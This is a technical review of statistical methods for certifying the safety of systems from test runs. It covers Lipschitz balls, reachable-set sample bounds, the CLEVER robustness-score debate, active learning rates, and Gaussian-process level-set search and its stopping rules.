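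The rolling-ball condition also rules out outward corners. A ball of radius r rolls freely inside a set if, at every boundary point, a ball of that radius can touch the point while staying inside the set. No ball can touch the corner of a square in this way. If a ball of radius r can roll freely both inside and outside, the set is called r-smooth, and its boundary then has a reach of at least r. The unit disc is 1-smooth. A disc with a rounded spike 0.01 wide can be at most 0.005-smooth. For a box-shaped input set, the tester can add a margin of r all around, which rounds the corners but includes some inputs that can't occur.

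Lew, Bonalli and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Convex Hull of the Image of a Set*, use r-smoothness to prove a tighter bound. Suppose every point on the boundary of the input set is within δ of a sampled boundary input. The plain Lipschitz argument gives a Hausdorff error of at most Lδ for the hull. Their theorem gives

½ (L/r + H) δ²,

where H is a Lipschitz constant for the derivative of F, so it limits how quickly the system's slope can change. For L = 1, r = 1, H = 0 and δ = 0.1, the plain bound is 0.1 and the new one is 0.005. Halving the spacing between samples halves the first and quarters the second. For a disc that the system leaves unchanged, the new bound is exact. It cuts the number of random edge draws needed for an error of 0.2, at 95% confidence, from 200 to 29.

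The improvement depends on r and H. With the rounded spike, r = 0.005 and the quadratic bound at δ = 0.1 is 1.0, ten times worse than the plain bound. It is better only when every boundary point is less than 0.01 from a sample. The theorem also requires F to have a derivative that changes without jumps and allows the outcome to move in every direction. That last requirement rules out the folding problem, because inputs in the interior then always produce outcomes in the interior. But many neural networks use the ReLU activation function, which is flat for negative inputs and rises in a straight line for positive ones. Its slope jumps at the corner, so no finite H exists and the quadratic bound doesn't apply, although the plain one does.

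Smoothness can also reduce what the tester has to sample. If the wind can change at every moment, a simulation with finer time steps has more wind values to sample, and ordinary sampling becomes less accurate. Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets*, prove that for smooth dynamics with a smooth, convex set of disturbances, the most extreme trajectories all come from a single differential equation, and each corresponds to a starting direction on a sphere. The tester can therefore sample only directions and solve the equation to find the worst wind at each moment, however fine the time steps are.

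### Where L comes from

All these results require a known L. The easiest way to estimate it is to run many tests and record the steepest slope between any two of them. But the true L is the steepest slope anywhere, so the recorded slope can never exceed it and will usually be lower. An L that is too low makes the certified balls too large and the padding too thin, and both errors are dangerous.

Estimating the slope bound L from the same tests is circular. If a hundred tests all miss the failure pocket between delays of 0.40 and 0.41, they usually miss its steep sides too. The steepest slope found might then be 2, and with L = 2 the balls around the tests the system passed would cover the pocket, so it would be wrongly certified as safe. Using a fresh batch of tests to estimate L doesn't fix this, because that batch can also miss the pocket.

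Searching for steep slopes works better than relying on random sampling to find them. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) uses a gradient search on a model that generates its output by following a learned velocity field. For each problem length, the search looked for the steepest change near states on 30 trajectories. The maximum levelled off at around 400 for longer problems, which supports the paper's assumption that L stays bounded as problems get longer. The highest value overall was 580, so L is at least roughly 580 if the numerical calculations are accurate. A certificate would need an upper bound on L, which this search does not provide.

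An upper bound on how much a neural network stretches distances has to be calculated, which one can do by bounding the stretch of each layer and multiplying the bounds together. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) starts from this kind of loose constant and notes that it is easy to compute. However, a loose bound makes the certified regions smaller. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, the product is 1,024. If the whole network stretches distances by at most a factor of 20, the radius of every certified ball would be about 50 times smaller than it could be.

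Tighter calculations take more time and memory. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports that verifiers computing bounds through a transformer's layers now work on models the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The paper also tested CROWN, an established verifier, on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time. On one type of recurrent network, the certified radius at a distance of 64 tokens was a tenth of the radius for adjacent tokens, and the time per bound grew roughly with the square of the distance. A stronger version of CROWN ran out of memory at a distance of 16 tokens.

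### The dispute over CLEVER

In 2018 researchers argued over whether a statistical estimate of L could fill this gap for image classifiers. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wanted a lower limit on the smallest alteration to an image that would change a network's answer, and they wanted it not to depend on any particular attack. A successful attack gives only an upper limit, since a better attack might need a smaller alteration.

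Their theorem uses the same ball argument. If the network scores its chosen class g higher than a rival class, and this difference changes by at most L per unit of distance, then no change to the image smaller than g/L can raise the rival's score above the chosen class's. The smallest such ratio over all rival classes is a lower limit on the distance to any misclassified image. Only the slopes near the original image matter, so a local L is enough, but the certificate then can't extend beyond the neighbourhood where that L holds.

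Weng and colleagues estimated the local Lipschitz constant L by measuring the gradient at random points around the image. The largest gradient in a batch of samples is below the true maximum. However, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict rare floods from past records, describes how the largest values from many batches are distributed, using a curve with a fixed upper end. They fitted such a curve, used its upper end as L, and called the resulting lower limit the CLEVER score. On large image classifiers, the scores agreed well with the sizes of the changes that strong attacks needed.

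Ian Goodfellow replied in the same year that gradient masking could make the score far too high. In gradient masking, a network's gradients are tiny or useless at almost every point even though its output still changes over short distances. A staircase function is the extreme case. Random samples almost always land on its flat steps, so the measured gradients are zero even though the function rises. When this happens, CLEVER underestimates L and overestimates the safe distance. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes his objection as a soundness problem, because the method only approximates a lower limit statistically. The objection also makes the score's agreement with attacks weaker evidence. Most strong attacks follow gradients too, so masking can distort both measurements in the same way.

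A true staircase has no Lipschitz constant, so it falls outside the theorem, but a network can approximate one closely while keeping L finite. Later that year, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) partly addressed this problem in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. Where a defence adds a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding the pixel values, they run the real step forwards but use a smooth approximation to compute gradients. They demonstrated this on a classifier with 121 layers. They also proved a version of the guarantee for twice-differentiable functions, which uses curvature as well as slope. The first change repairs a known kind of masking, provided the tester recognises it and finds a good approximation. Both methods still estimate their constants from samples.

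CLEVER remains in use as a measure of robustness. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library, includes it and caps the score at the radius of the sampled neighbourhood. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) still presents it as a way to estimate a local Lipschitz constant. It is probably useful for comparing networks that have similar architectures and no gradient masking. But Goodfellow's objection to using it as a certificate still holds, and for that purpose a tester needs the bounds computed by verifiers such as CROWN.

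### Safety balls for continuous systems

*On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) addresses the same question for the reachable sets of neural ODEs, networks that specify how fast a system's state changes at each moment. The researchers begin with a ball of possible starting states and follow the path from its centre. They then estimate how far from this path any other start can end up. The start that ends up farthest away always lies on the surface of the ball, so they draw random starts there and improve them by gradient search.

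Let m be the largest final distance found so far and μ a tolerance slightly above 1, say 1.1. They want to show that no start ends up farther away than μm. If a start x ends at distance d(x), and λ limits how much the system stretches distances around x, then no start within

(μm − d(x)) / λ

of x can exceed μm. This is the Lipschitz ball again, with μm as the threshold. Each random ball has a calculable chance of containing the most extreme start, equal to its share of the surface. The algorithm keeps drawing until at least one ball contains that start with the required probability.

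This method bounds λ using interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, rather than estimating λ from samples. The result is a true upper bound, so the guarantee is sound. Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues (2022) tried the method in *GoTube*, but it took too long even for a simple model of a car. They blamed mainly the interval arithmetic and replaced it with a statistical estimate.

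GoTube measures the stretching factor λ_x at each sampled start, then estimates how fast that factor can change from one start to another. If it rises by at most Δλ per unit of distance, the radius r of the ball solves

λ_x r + Δλ r² = μm − d(x).

With λ_x = 2 and 0.3 on the right-hand side, the radius would be 0.15 if the stretching factor were constant. With Δλ = 10, it is 0.1. The algorithm takes Δλ from a high quantile of the changes it infers from the samples. It is designed to reach a chosen confidence, such as 95%, that no starting point ends up outside the final tube.

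The speedup was large. Gruenbacher and colleagues tested two neural controllers that balance a pole on a cart. GoTube computed reachable sets for ten seconds of motion, while the sets from four deterministic tools all grew without limit before then. But the circularity remains, now in the rate at which the slope changes instead of in the slope itself. For any fixed number of samples, some smooth system has a spike so narrow that the samples will almost certainly miss it, and GoTube would then compute the same tube as it would without the spike. Their convergence theorem is therefore only asymptotic.

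*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) uses GoTube in a setting where this weakness is tolerable. They train a novice controller alongside an expert one, and use a GoTube tube around the expert's usual path to decide when the expert should take over. They set the confidence at only 80%. In their simulations, a poor tube makes training somewhat less efficient, whereas a planner that relied on it to avoid a wall could crash.

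### Testing the constant

The guarantee depends on L being at least as large as the steepest slope in the region. A tester who doesn't know whether the region is safe may not know that slope either, and a certificate based on too small an L looks as rigorous as a valid one.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, replies that the constant L is a "falsifiable engineering claim" that better estimation can strengthen. A tester who reports that L = 2 makes a claim about the space between the tests, which is an advantage over reporting only that no test failed. Any two tests whose scores differ by more than twice the distance between them would refute that claim, and a critic can search for such a pair even where every test passes.

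The delay example shows roughly how much this helps. Suppose that away from the pocket the clearance is 0.8 metres, and that near the pocket it falls at a slope of 100. It then starts to fall 0.003 before the pocket on either side, so the steep zone is 0.016 wide, while the pocket is only 0.010 wide. If each test also returns the slope at its delay, a hundred random tests fail to refute L = 2 about 20% of the time, whereas they miss the pocket itself about 37% of the time. Checking the slope therefore catches some pockets that the scores alone would miss, but the false constant still goes undetected in about one campaign in five.

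Scrivens's own experiment shows that an estimated L can be hard to trust. It applies the ball argument to changes in a network's weights. If a model is safe with some margin, every modified version within a distance of that margin divided by L is safe too. The model was GPT-2 with 147,456 added weights, and it counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. Scrivens measured slopes in 100 random directions and multiplied the result by a safety factor of five to get L = 0.168. With a margin of 16.31, the formula gives a radius of about 97, but the experiment used a ball with a radius of only 2.53. All 50 modified models tested inside that ball were safe.

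Outside that ball, 8 of 100 modified models were unsafe, all at distances of more than about 3.8. If any of the eight was closer than 97, then L = 0.168 is too low, even with the safety factor. The 50 successes inside the small ball would still be valid test results, but the estimated L could no longer be used to certify the space between them. For smaller sets of up to 17,408 weights, Scrivens instead calculates L from the network's structure, so the guarantee doesn't depend on which directions the tester tried.

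## How many tests convergence takes

The convergence theorem for randUP does not give the number of runs needed. The padded-hull theorem does, but only after the tester has worked out L, D and Λ for a particular system. Neither theorem directly shows how the number grows with the number of state variables or the length of the prediction. Liu and colleagues give two bounds, one on how many random runs are enough and one on how many are too few. They estimate the reachable set itself, including any holes and dents, not just its convex hull.

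### From missed probability to distance

Their system starts from a random state and evolves by a fixed rule for a time T. This includes a machine with a fixed controller but not one whose controls could be anything.

Suppose an estimate comes no closer than r to some reachable state. It then contains nothing within r of that state, so it misses all the probability in that ball. If every such ball holds at least probability p, an estimate that misses less than p in total must come within r of every reachable state. That turns a probability-mass guarantee into a geometric one. Liu and colleagues derive p from three assumptions:

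1. The set of starting states is thick everywhere. They require its complement to have a reach of at least r₀. An outward corner or spike of the set is a notch in the complement, so this rules out both. A ball of radius s around any starting state, with s at most r₀, then has at least 1/2ⁿ of its volume inside the set, where n is the number of state variables.
2. The sampling density is at least ρ times the uniform density everywhere in the starting set. The same small ball therefore has probability at least ρ(s/2R)ⁿ, where R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the whole starting set.
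3. The dynamics are Lipschitz. Here L limits how much the system's velocity can differ between nearby states, so two trajectories can move apart by a factor of at most e^(LT). All starts within e^(−LT)r of each other end within r of each other.

Combining the three gives

p = ρ · (r / (2e^(LT)R))ⁿ.

If points are drawn uniformly from a unit disc and the system leaves them unchanged, then p is 0.01 for r = 0.2, so an estimate that misses less than 1% of the probability is within 0.2 of every point in the disc. In a twelve-dimensional ball, the estimate must miss less than one part in a trillion to guarantee the same distance. A certificate that tolerates 1%, like the one for the quadrotor, is far too loose to give that guarantee.

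If any one of the assumptions fails, a ball around a reachable state can contain almost no samples. The disc with a thin spike violates the first assumption. The second fails when the sampling density fades to zero at the edge of a disc, as in two of the three distributions that Liu and colleagues compared. In the more extreme of these, the probability of a sample landing within distance r of an edge point shrinks as r⁶ instead of r², so hitting a ball half as wide takes 64 times as many draws instead of 4 times as many.

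The paper illustrates what happens without the third assumption with a system whose velocity is the square of its position. A state that starts at 3 goes to infinity at time 1/3. By time 0.32 it has reached 75, and its distance from nearby states has grown by a factor of 625.

The conversion controls only one half of the Hausdorff distance, because an estimate that comes close to every reachable state can still extend beyond the reachable set. The sampled outcomes alone never extend beyond it, a union of balls of radius h can do so by up to h, and a convex hull also fills in holes. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues used balls of radius 0.05, and the error levelled off at about 0.05 no matter how many uniform runs they added.

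### An upper and a lower bound

Both bounds depend mainly on the ratio

q = e^(LT)R / r,

which compares the size of the starting set, after the greatest possible stretching, with the accuracy the tester wants. With probability at least 1 − δ, every reachable state lies within r of a sampled outcome if

N ≥ ((4q)ⁿ / ρ) · [n ln(8q) + ln(1/δ)].

In the other direction, suppose that

N < ½ (q/2)ⁿ · ln(1/(2δ)).

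Then for any method of estimating the set from N independent outcomes, the error exceeds r with probability greater than δ on at least one system that satisfies the assumptions. This is a minimax bound, meaning it describes the best possible method on the system that is worst for that method. It applies when R is at least 4r₀ and r is small compared with e^(LT)r₀.

Halving r doubles q, and so does doubling R or extending T until the possible stretching doubles. Each of these multiplies the lower bound by 2ⁿ, and the upper bound by slightly more. Extra confidence requires far fewer additional tests. Raising it from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the lower bound by only 2.7.

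Suppose the dynamics can double distances and the tester wants an accuracy of a tenth of R. Then q = 20. With δ = 0.05, the lower bound is about 1.15 × 10ⁿ:

| State variables | Too few below | Enough, with uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 115 | about 84,000 |
| 5 | 115,000 | about 93 billion |
| 10 | 11.5 billion | about 6 × 10²⁰ |

Liu and colleagues describe the bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors. This holds for a fixed dimension n as the accuracy changes, but the gap between the columns grows roughly as 8ⁿ. In ten dimensions it is a factor of about 50 billion, so a tester can't use the table to plan the number of runs. The table does show that a few million would not be enough in the worst case.

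The proof of the lower bound uses two identical solid balls, each with a small hole in a different place, much like the pocket in the delay example. After time T, each hole has a radius just over 2r. The centre of one ball's hole belongs to the other ball, so the two sets are more than 2r apart and no estimate can be within r of both. A method that was accurate on both would therefore have to distinguish which set the runs came from, but the runs are consistent with both sets until one of them lands where the other set has its hole.

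With q = 20 and two state variables, each run has about a 1% chance of doing so. All N runs miss with probability 0.99^N, and the method can then only guess. Keeping its chance of error below 5% on both sets takes about 229 runs. (The theorem gives half that number because its proof uses a simpler inequality.)

An engineer may need fewer runs than this bound. The two systems in the proof differ only in their starting sets, which the estimator doesn't know but an engineer usually does. The proof also depends on holes in the reachable set. If the engineer knows that the set is convex, it has no holes, and even when there are holes, treating them as reachable only makes a planner more cautious. The dynamics in the proof also stretch distances by the maximum amount in every direction. For a particular system, the number of runs depends on the probability of the least likely neighbourhood of size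 r, which may be much higher than in the worst case.

Liu and colleagues later tightened the analysis in two ways. First, they replaced L with a constant μ that measures only how fast trajectories move apart. For example, if a system's velocity is −x, the distance between trajectories halves by time 0.69, but the original bound uses L = 1 and allows that distance to double. Using μ = −1 instead makes q four times smaller and the sample size that guarantees coverage about 4ⁿ times smaller.

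They also allowed starting sets with outward corners, which matters because engineers often describe starting conditions as a box. The upper bound on the number of runs is inversely proportional to the share of a small ball around the sharpest corner that lies inside the set. That share is about 1/2 at a smooth edge, 1/24 at a 15-degree corner in the plane, and 1/1024 at the corner of a ten-dimensional box. For sufficiently sharp corners, the lower bound is also inversely proportional to this share, so no method that sees only independent outcomes can avoid the increase in runs.

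### The robot-arm experiment

Both lower bounds apply only to independent runs, so they don't limit adversarial sampling, which chooses new runs based on earlier ones. Liu and colleagues therefore tested Lew and Pavone's adversarial method on simulated robot arms with two, three and four links. Each arm's state consists of an angle and a velocity for each joint, giving 4, 6 or 8 variables. Each variable started within 0.1 of its central value, and the arm moved for one second under a deliberately weak controller. The researchers took the convex hull of the final states and counted every adversarial run towards a budget of up to 3,000.

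For each arm, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the error against the logarithm of the number of runs, N. A slope of −m means that the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−m), so halving the error takes 2^(1/m) times as many runs.

| State variables | Slope, uniform | Slope, adversarial | Runs to halve the error, uniform | Runs to halve the error, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.2806 | −0.3535 | 12 times | 7 times |
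| 6 | −0.2094 | −0.2701 | 27 times | 13 times |
| 8 | −0.1662 | −0.2224 | 65 times | 23 times |

Even uniform sampling did better on these arms than the worst-case rate of 2ⁿ, which would be 16, 64 and 256 times. Both methods still did much worse as the arms gained joints. The starting box extended only 0.1 from its centre along each axis, yet the reported improvements imply that after 3,000 runs on the four-link arm, the error was about 0.12 with uniform sampling and 0.08 with adversarial sampling.

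Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarial sampling improves the constants but not the scaling. A constant-factor improvement would leave the slope unchanged, and their slopes differ, but part of the difference comes from the smallest budgets. With three runs, adversarial sampling was 3–5% worse than uniform sampling on the two larger arms, and its advantage then grew with the budget. On the two-link arm, the advantage settled at about 40% from 300 runs onwards, which is consistent with a constant-factor improvement. On the four-link arm, it had reached 31% at 3,000 runs and was still growing, so the experiment is too short to show whether it would level off.

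That 31% is worth more than it sounds. At the fitted uniform rate, matching it would take about nine times as many uniform runs.

### What adaptive testing can gain

The theory of adaptive testing is more precise for the other problem, mapping which inputs are safe. Machine-learning researchers study this problem as active learning, in which each new test can depend on earlier results. In passive learning, the tester fixes all the inputs in advance or draws them at random. Each test passes or fails, and the aim is to find the boundary where the chance of passing is 50%.

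With one parameter and no noise, using earlier results to choose each test greatly reduces the number needed. Suppose a drone is safe at every delay below some unknown limit and fails at every delay above it. The tester tries the midpoint of the range, keeps the half that must contain the limit, and repeats. Ten tests locate the limit to within 1/2048 of the range, whereas evenly spaced tests would need 1,023 to do as well. But the method depends on there being a single limit. If delays range from 0 to 1 and the drone fails only between 0.40 and 0.41, the first test at 0.5 passes, all later tests are above 0.5, and the search misses the failures.

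Castro and Nowak (2008), in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, work out the best possible rates for any number of parameters. Their answer depends on two properties of the boundary. The first is its Hölder smoothness α, roughly the number of times one can differentiate it. A boundary with α = 1 has a limited slope but may have kinks, while one with α = 2 also bends gradually. In n parameters, the boundary's complexity is

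s = (n − 1)/α.

The second property, k, describes the noise. With k = 1, the chance of passing jumps at the boundary, or there is no noise at all. With k = 2, it passes through 50% at a steady slope, so tests near the boundary are close to coin flips. The excess risk is how much more often the estimated map gives the wrong verdict than the true map would, on uniformly drawn inputs. On the hardest boundaries of each kind, the best possible methods reduce it at these rates:

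- passive testing: N^(−k/(2k + s − 1))
- active testing: N^(−k/(2k + s − 2))

Castro and Nowak's earlier paper *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning* (2006) covers the one-parameter case, where s = 0. With k = 2, the rates are N^(−2/3) for passive testing and N^(−1) for active testing.

The difference is easier to see in terms of distance. Ignoring constants and logarithms, these are the numbers of tests that would bring the typical distance between the estimated and the true boundary down to 0.01:

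| Parameters | Smoothness α | Noise k | Passive | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 10⁷ | 10⁵ |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 10¹¹ | 10⁹ |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ |

Active testing needs 100 times fewer tests in every row, a factor equal to the inverse of the target distance. Castro and Nowak's algorithm lays a grid of parallel lines across the input space, searches along each line for the point where it crosses the boundary, and joins these points with smooth curves. The saving comes from adaptive search, which needs few tests per line, but the tester still needs enough lines to cover the other n − 1 dimensions. A smooth boundary needs few lines because the curves between them are accurate. A rough boundary in ten parameters needs so many lines that active testing is impractical too.

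These rates also depend on assumptions that a safety tester may not be able to make. Each line must cross the boundary exactly once, which excludes isolated pockets of failure. The algorithm requires the values of α and k in advance, and *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) notes that such parameters are never known in practice. The distances in the table are averages over the boundary, so they do not bound the Hausdorff distance.

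*Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021) shows that the gain from active learning can vanish under a broader noise condition. This condition allows more than one map to be equally good, for example because some inputs pass exactly half the time. Under it, no active method improves on the passive rate for nearly uniform inputs in commonly studied settings.

### The undecided band around a smooth boundary

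An operator can't tell from a small average error which verdicts are wrong. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies a method that considers every boundary in a permitted class consistent with all the test results. The method gives a verdict only where all these boundaries agree, and leaves other inputs undecided. Its verdicts must be correct if the true boundary belongs to the class and the results contain no noise.

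They then ask which inputs keep a certain verdict even if something shifts them by up to a distance η, and call these the safely-reliable region. For the drone, an input would qualify if the verdict were still certain after small changes in noise and delay. On a unit cube of n parameters, the probability of drawing an input outside this region is at most

2b(C + 1)η + a term proportional to ε^(α/(n − 1 + α)).

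Here b is the highest value of the sampling density, C limits the boundary's slope and higher derivatives, and ε is the largest share of inputs that a boundary fitting the tests can classify differently from the true one. The density must also stay above some positive minimum, for much the same reason as in Liu and colleagues' conversion. Without that minimum, two boundaries could be far apart even though inputs would very rarely fall between them.

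More tests reduce ε and narrow the undecided band, but the band shrinks more slowly than ε. With two parameters and α = 2, the exponent is 2/3, so making ε ten times smaller narrows the band by a factor of about 4.6. The first term doesn't shrink. With uniform inputs, C = 1 and η = 0.01, it is 4% of the input space.

The theorem requires α to be greater than n − 1. A boundary with kinks fails this condition even in two dimensions, and in ten dimensions the boundary needs more than nine orders of smoothness. Balcan and colleagues calculate the number of tests from the VC dimension, the largest number of points that boundaries in the class can separate in every possible way. With tiny wiggles, a smooth boundary can pass just above or just below each of any number of points, so the VC dimension of smooth boundaries is infinite and the formula gives no finite number of tests. The relation between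 ε and the width of the band still holds, but a tester would need another way to work out how many tests bring ε down to a given value.

Balcan and colleagues also prove that no finite number of tests eliminates the band. If no test falls exactly on the boundary, the whole boundary could be slightly higher or lower without contradicting any result, so inputs close enough to it stay undecided.

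## Searching for the failure boundary and deciding when to stop

Castro and Nowak's method requires the tester to know how smooth the boundary is and that each search line crosses it once. Testers more often make assumptions about the score instead. They fit a statistical model to the existing scores, use it to predict scores at untested inputs, and run the next test where the predicted verdict is least certain. This method, called level-set estimation, labels each input safe, unsafe or undecided.

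### Predicting the scores between tests

The usual model is a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown score as a random draw from a family of functions. The tester picks the family by choosing a kernel, a formula for how strongly the scores at two inputs are related. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)),

where s is the standard deviation of the score before any tests and ℓ is the length-scale. Inputs much closer together than ℓ have nearly equal scores, and inputs several ℓ apart have almost unrelated ones.

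After some tests, the prediction at an untested input x is a normal distribution with mean and variance

μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x).

y lists the observed scores, m is the mean before any tests, and σ² is the noise variance. K holds the kernel values between every pair of tested inputs, and k(x) holds those between x and each tested input. The observed scores appear only in the first formula, so for a fixed kernel the uncertainty depends only on where the tests were, and an alarming score does not increase it.

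The tester then takes an interval around the mean, such as 1.96 standard deviations on either side for 95% confidence. An input is safe if its whole interval lies above the threshold h, unsafe if the whole interval lies below, and undecided otherwise.

### The straddle rule

Bryan, Schneider and colleagues (2005), in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, proposed a simple rule for choosing the next test. They draw a batch of random candidates and test the one with the highest value of

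straddle(x) = 1.96 √v(x) − |μ(x) − h|.

The value is positive exactly when the 95% interval contains the threshold. It is highest where the prediction is uncertain and close to the threshold.

They compared the rule with simpler ones on known functions, counting the tests needed to label 99% of points correctly with two parameters and 95% with four:

| How the tester chooses | Two parameters | Two parameters, with jumps | Four parameters |
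|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 617 | 7,727 | 6,254 |
| Where the label is closest to a coin flip | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 6,121 |
| Where the uncertainty is greatest | 207 | 4,306 | 2,320 |
| Straddle | 106 | 963 | 1,265 |

The coin-flip rule does badly because it finds one point on the boundary and keeps testing around it, much like the boundary-refining search in Moss and colleagues' toy example. Straddle avoids this because its first term shrinks where tests accumulate.

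Bryan and colleagues also used the straddle rule to find which values of seven cosmological parameters fit measurements of the radiation left over from the early universe. The values that fit form three separate regions. An earlier grid of 5.6 million points had none in the third region, while their search placed 5,488 of its roughly 600,000 points there. The search began with several hundred thousand random points, so random sampling may have found the third region before they applied the straddle rule.

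### A search that must end

The straddle rule came without a proof that the search finishes or that its labels are right. Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, supplied both for a similar algorithm. It works on a finite list D of candidate inputs and allows an error ε in the score:

1. For each undecided candidate, compute the interval μ(x) ± √β · √v(x) and keep only the part that overlaps all its earlier intervals.
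2. Label the candidate safe if the lower end is above h − ε, and unsafe if the upper end is at or below h + ε. Labels are final.
3. For each candidate still undecided, measure how far its interval extends beyond the threshold on either side, and take the smaller of the two distances. This is its ambiguity. Test the candidate with the largest ambiguity.
4. Repeat until no candidate is undecided.

With √β = 1.96 and without the overlap in step 1, the ambiguity is the same as the straddle value. But 95% confidence at one point is too weak for a claim about every candidate at every step, so Gotovos and colleagues widen the intervals as the search goes on:

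β_t = 2 log(|D| π² t² / (6δ)).

With 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, √β is about 6.3 at the hundredth test, so the intervals are more than three times as wide as the usual 95% intervals.

The search then ends after at most T tests, where T is the smallest whole number that satisfies

T / (β_T γ_T) ≥ C / ε².

C depends on the noise, and γ_T is the most information that any T tests could provide about the score. For smooth kernels, γ_T grows slowly because nearby tests provide much of the same information. For the squared-exponential kernel with d parameters, the condition becomes T / (log T)^(d+2) ≥ C′/ε², for another constant C′. Halving ε takes more than four times as many tests, because the logarithm grows too. Starting from a million tests, it takes about 5.7 times as many with one parameter and about 190 times as many with ten. Adding parameters also raises the number of tests needed before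 ε is halved. At a million tests, (log T)^(d+2) is about 2,600 with one parameter and about 5 × 10¹³ with ten, so in ten dimensions the bound is far too loose to help plan a test campaign, though the search itself may end much sooner.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every label is correct to within ε. An input labelled safe can therefore have a score as much as ε below the threshold. A tester who can't accept that can run the search with the threshold raised by ε.

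The theorem assumes that the score is a draw from the Gaussian process with the tester's kernel, and that the noise is normal with a known variance. It also covers only the inputs on the list. This limited coverage is the easier problem to fix, though a finer list doesn't help if the kernel is wrong. Because β grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, going from 1,000 candidates to a million raises √β from 6.3 to 7.3.

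### Eleven clean tests

Suppose a tester flies the drone at delays of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and it clears the wall by 0.8 metres every time. The failure pocket now lies between 0.445 and 0.455, halfway between two tests, and the clearance returns to 0.8 metres within 0.003 of the pocket's edges.

The tester models the clearance with a squared-exponential kernel, a starting mean of 0.5 metres (the threshold) and a starting standard deviation of 0.3 metres. Consider the delay of 0.45 and its two nearest tests, and ignore noise. The share of the starting standard deviation that remains is

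√(1 − 2a²/(1 + b)), with a = exp(−0.05²/(2ℓ²)) and b = exp(−0.1²/(2ℓ²)).

Here a is the correlation between the midpoint and either test, and b is the correlation between the two tests. The result depends almost entirely on ℓ:

| Length-scale ℓ | Standard deviation remaining | 95% interval at a delay of 0.45 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% | 0.79 to 0.82 m | Safe |
| 0.1 | 17% | 0.73 to 0.93 m | Safe |
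| 0.05 | 59% | 0.47 to 1.17 m | Undecided |
| 0.02 | 99.8% | −0.06 to 1.11 m | Undecided |

(Nothing in this simple model rules out a negative clearance.)

The same flights and scores lead to different conclusions depending on ℓ. With ℓ = 0.3, the two tests leave the model uncertain by only a couple of centimetres, yet the drone still hits the wall at 0.45. With ℓ = 0.02, the tests provide no useful information at the midpoint, where the model still gives failure a probability of about 46%.

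The length-scale also determines where the search goes next. With ℓ = 0.3, the straddle value at 0.45 is −0.29, so the rule does not select that point. With ℓ = 0.02, the value is 0.56, and the search moves to the ten midpoints, one of which is in the pocket. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a study of antenna settings, notes that the length-scale affects both the smoothness of the estimate and the width of the intervals that guide exploration.

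The common method of choosing the length-scale that makes the observed scores most probable is circular here, because it uses the clean tests to select a model under which those tests are conclusive. Two neighbouring scores of 0.8 metres are about five times as probable under ℓ = 0.3 as under ℓ = 0.02, and the ratio is far larger for all eleven scores together. Estimating a Lipschitz constant from tests that miss the steep parts is circular in the same way.

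### A settled map can be wrong

People use "converged" to mean either that further tests no longer change a search's map or that the map is right. With ℓ = 0.3, the drone's map labels everything safe after eleven tests and the straddle value is negative everywhere, so the search has converged in the first sense, but the map is wrong. Gotovos and colleagues' theorem connects the two senses only if the kernel is correct.

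A search can also run too long. *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues, 2025) found that a search that stops only when every point has a label often used up its whole budget, even though its map had stopped improving. Some points had scores so close to the threshold that noisy tests could not show which side they were on.

Their remedy is a third label for points that are too close to call, meaning that the score is within ε/2 of the threshold. For each candidate x, the model gives the probabilities that x is above the threshold, that it is below, and that it lies outside the too-close band. Let r(x) be the smallest of these three. The search tests the candidate with the largest r(x) and stops when

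1 − Σ r(x) ≥ δ,

where the sum runs over all candidates and δ is the desired confidence, such as 0.99. Ishibashi and colleagues prove that all the labels are then correct at once with at least that probability. The argument adds up the chances of error at the individual points. For a safety tester this guarantee is also stricter than the earlier one, because a point labelled safe must be above the threshold itself. The allowance for error applies only to the points that are too close to call.

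They tried the rule on standard test functions with 400 candidates each, and on measurements of two silicon ingots, each with a grid of 161 by 121 points, to find regions too contaminated for solar cells. The rule stopped the search at about the time the map's accuracy levelled off. A competing rule, which stops when simulated accuracy reaches a target, sometimes stopped while the map was still improving. The rules for choosing tests made little difference. None clearly beat testing where the uncertainty was greatest, whereas in Bryan and colleagues' comparison straddle had needed about half as many tests as that method.

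The stopping rule can't detect a wrong length-scale, because every probability in its sum comes from the fitted model. In the drone example, ℓ = 0.3 makes the sum almost zero, and the search stops after eleven tests with a stated confidence above 99%. With ℓ = 0.02, the candidate at 0.45 alone contributes about 0.46, so the confidence can't exceed 54%.

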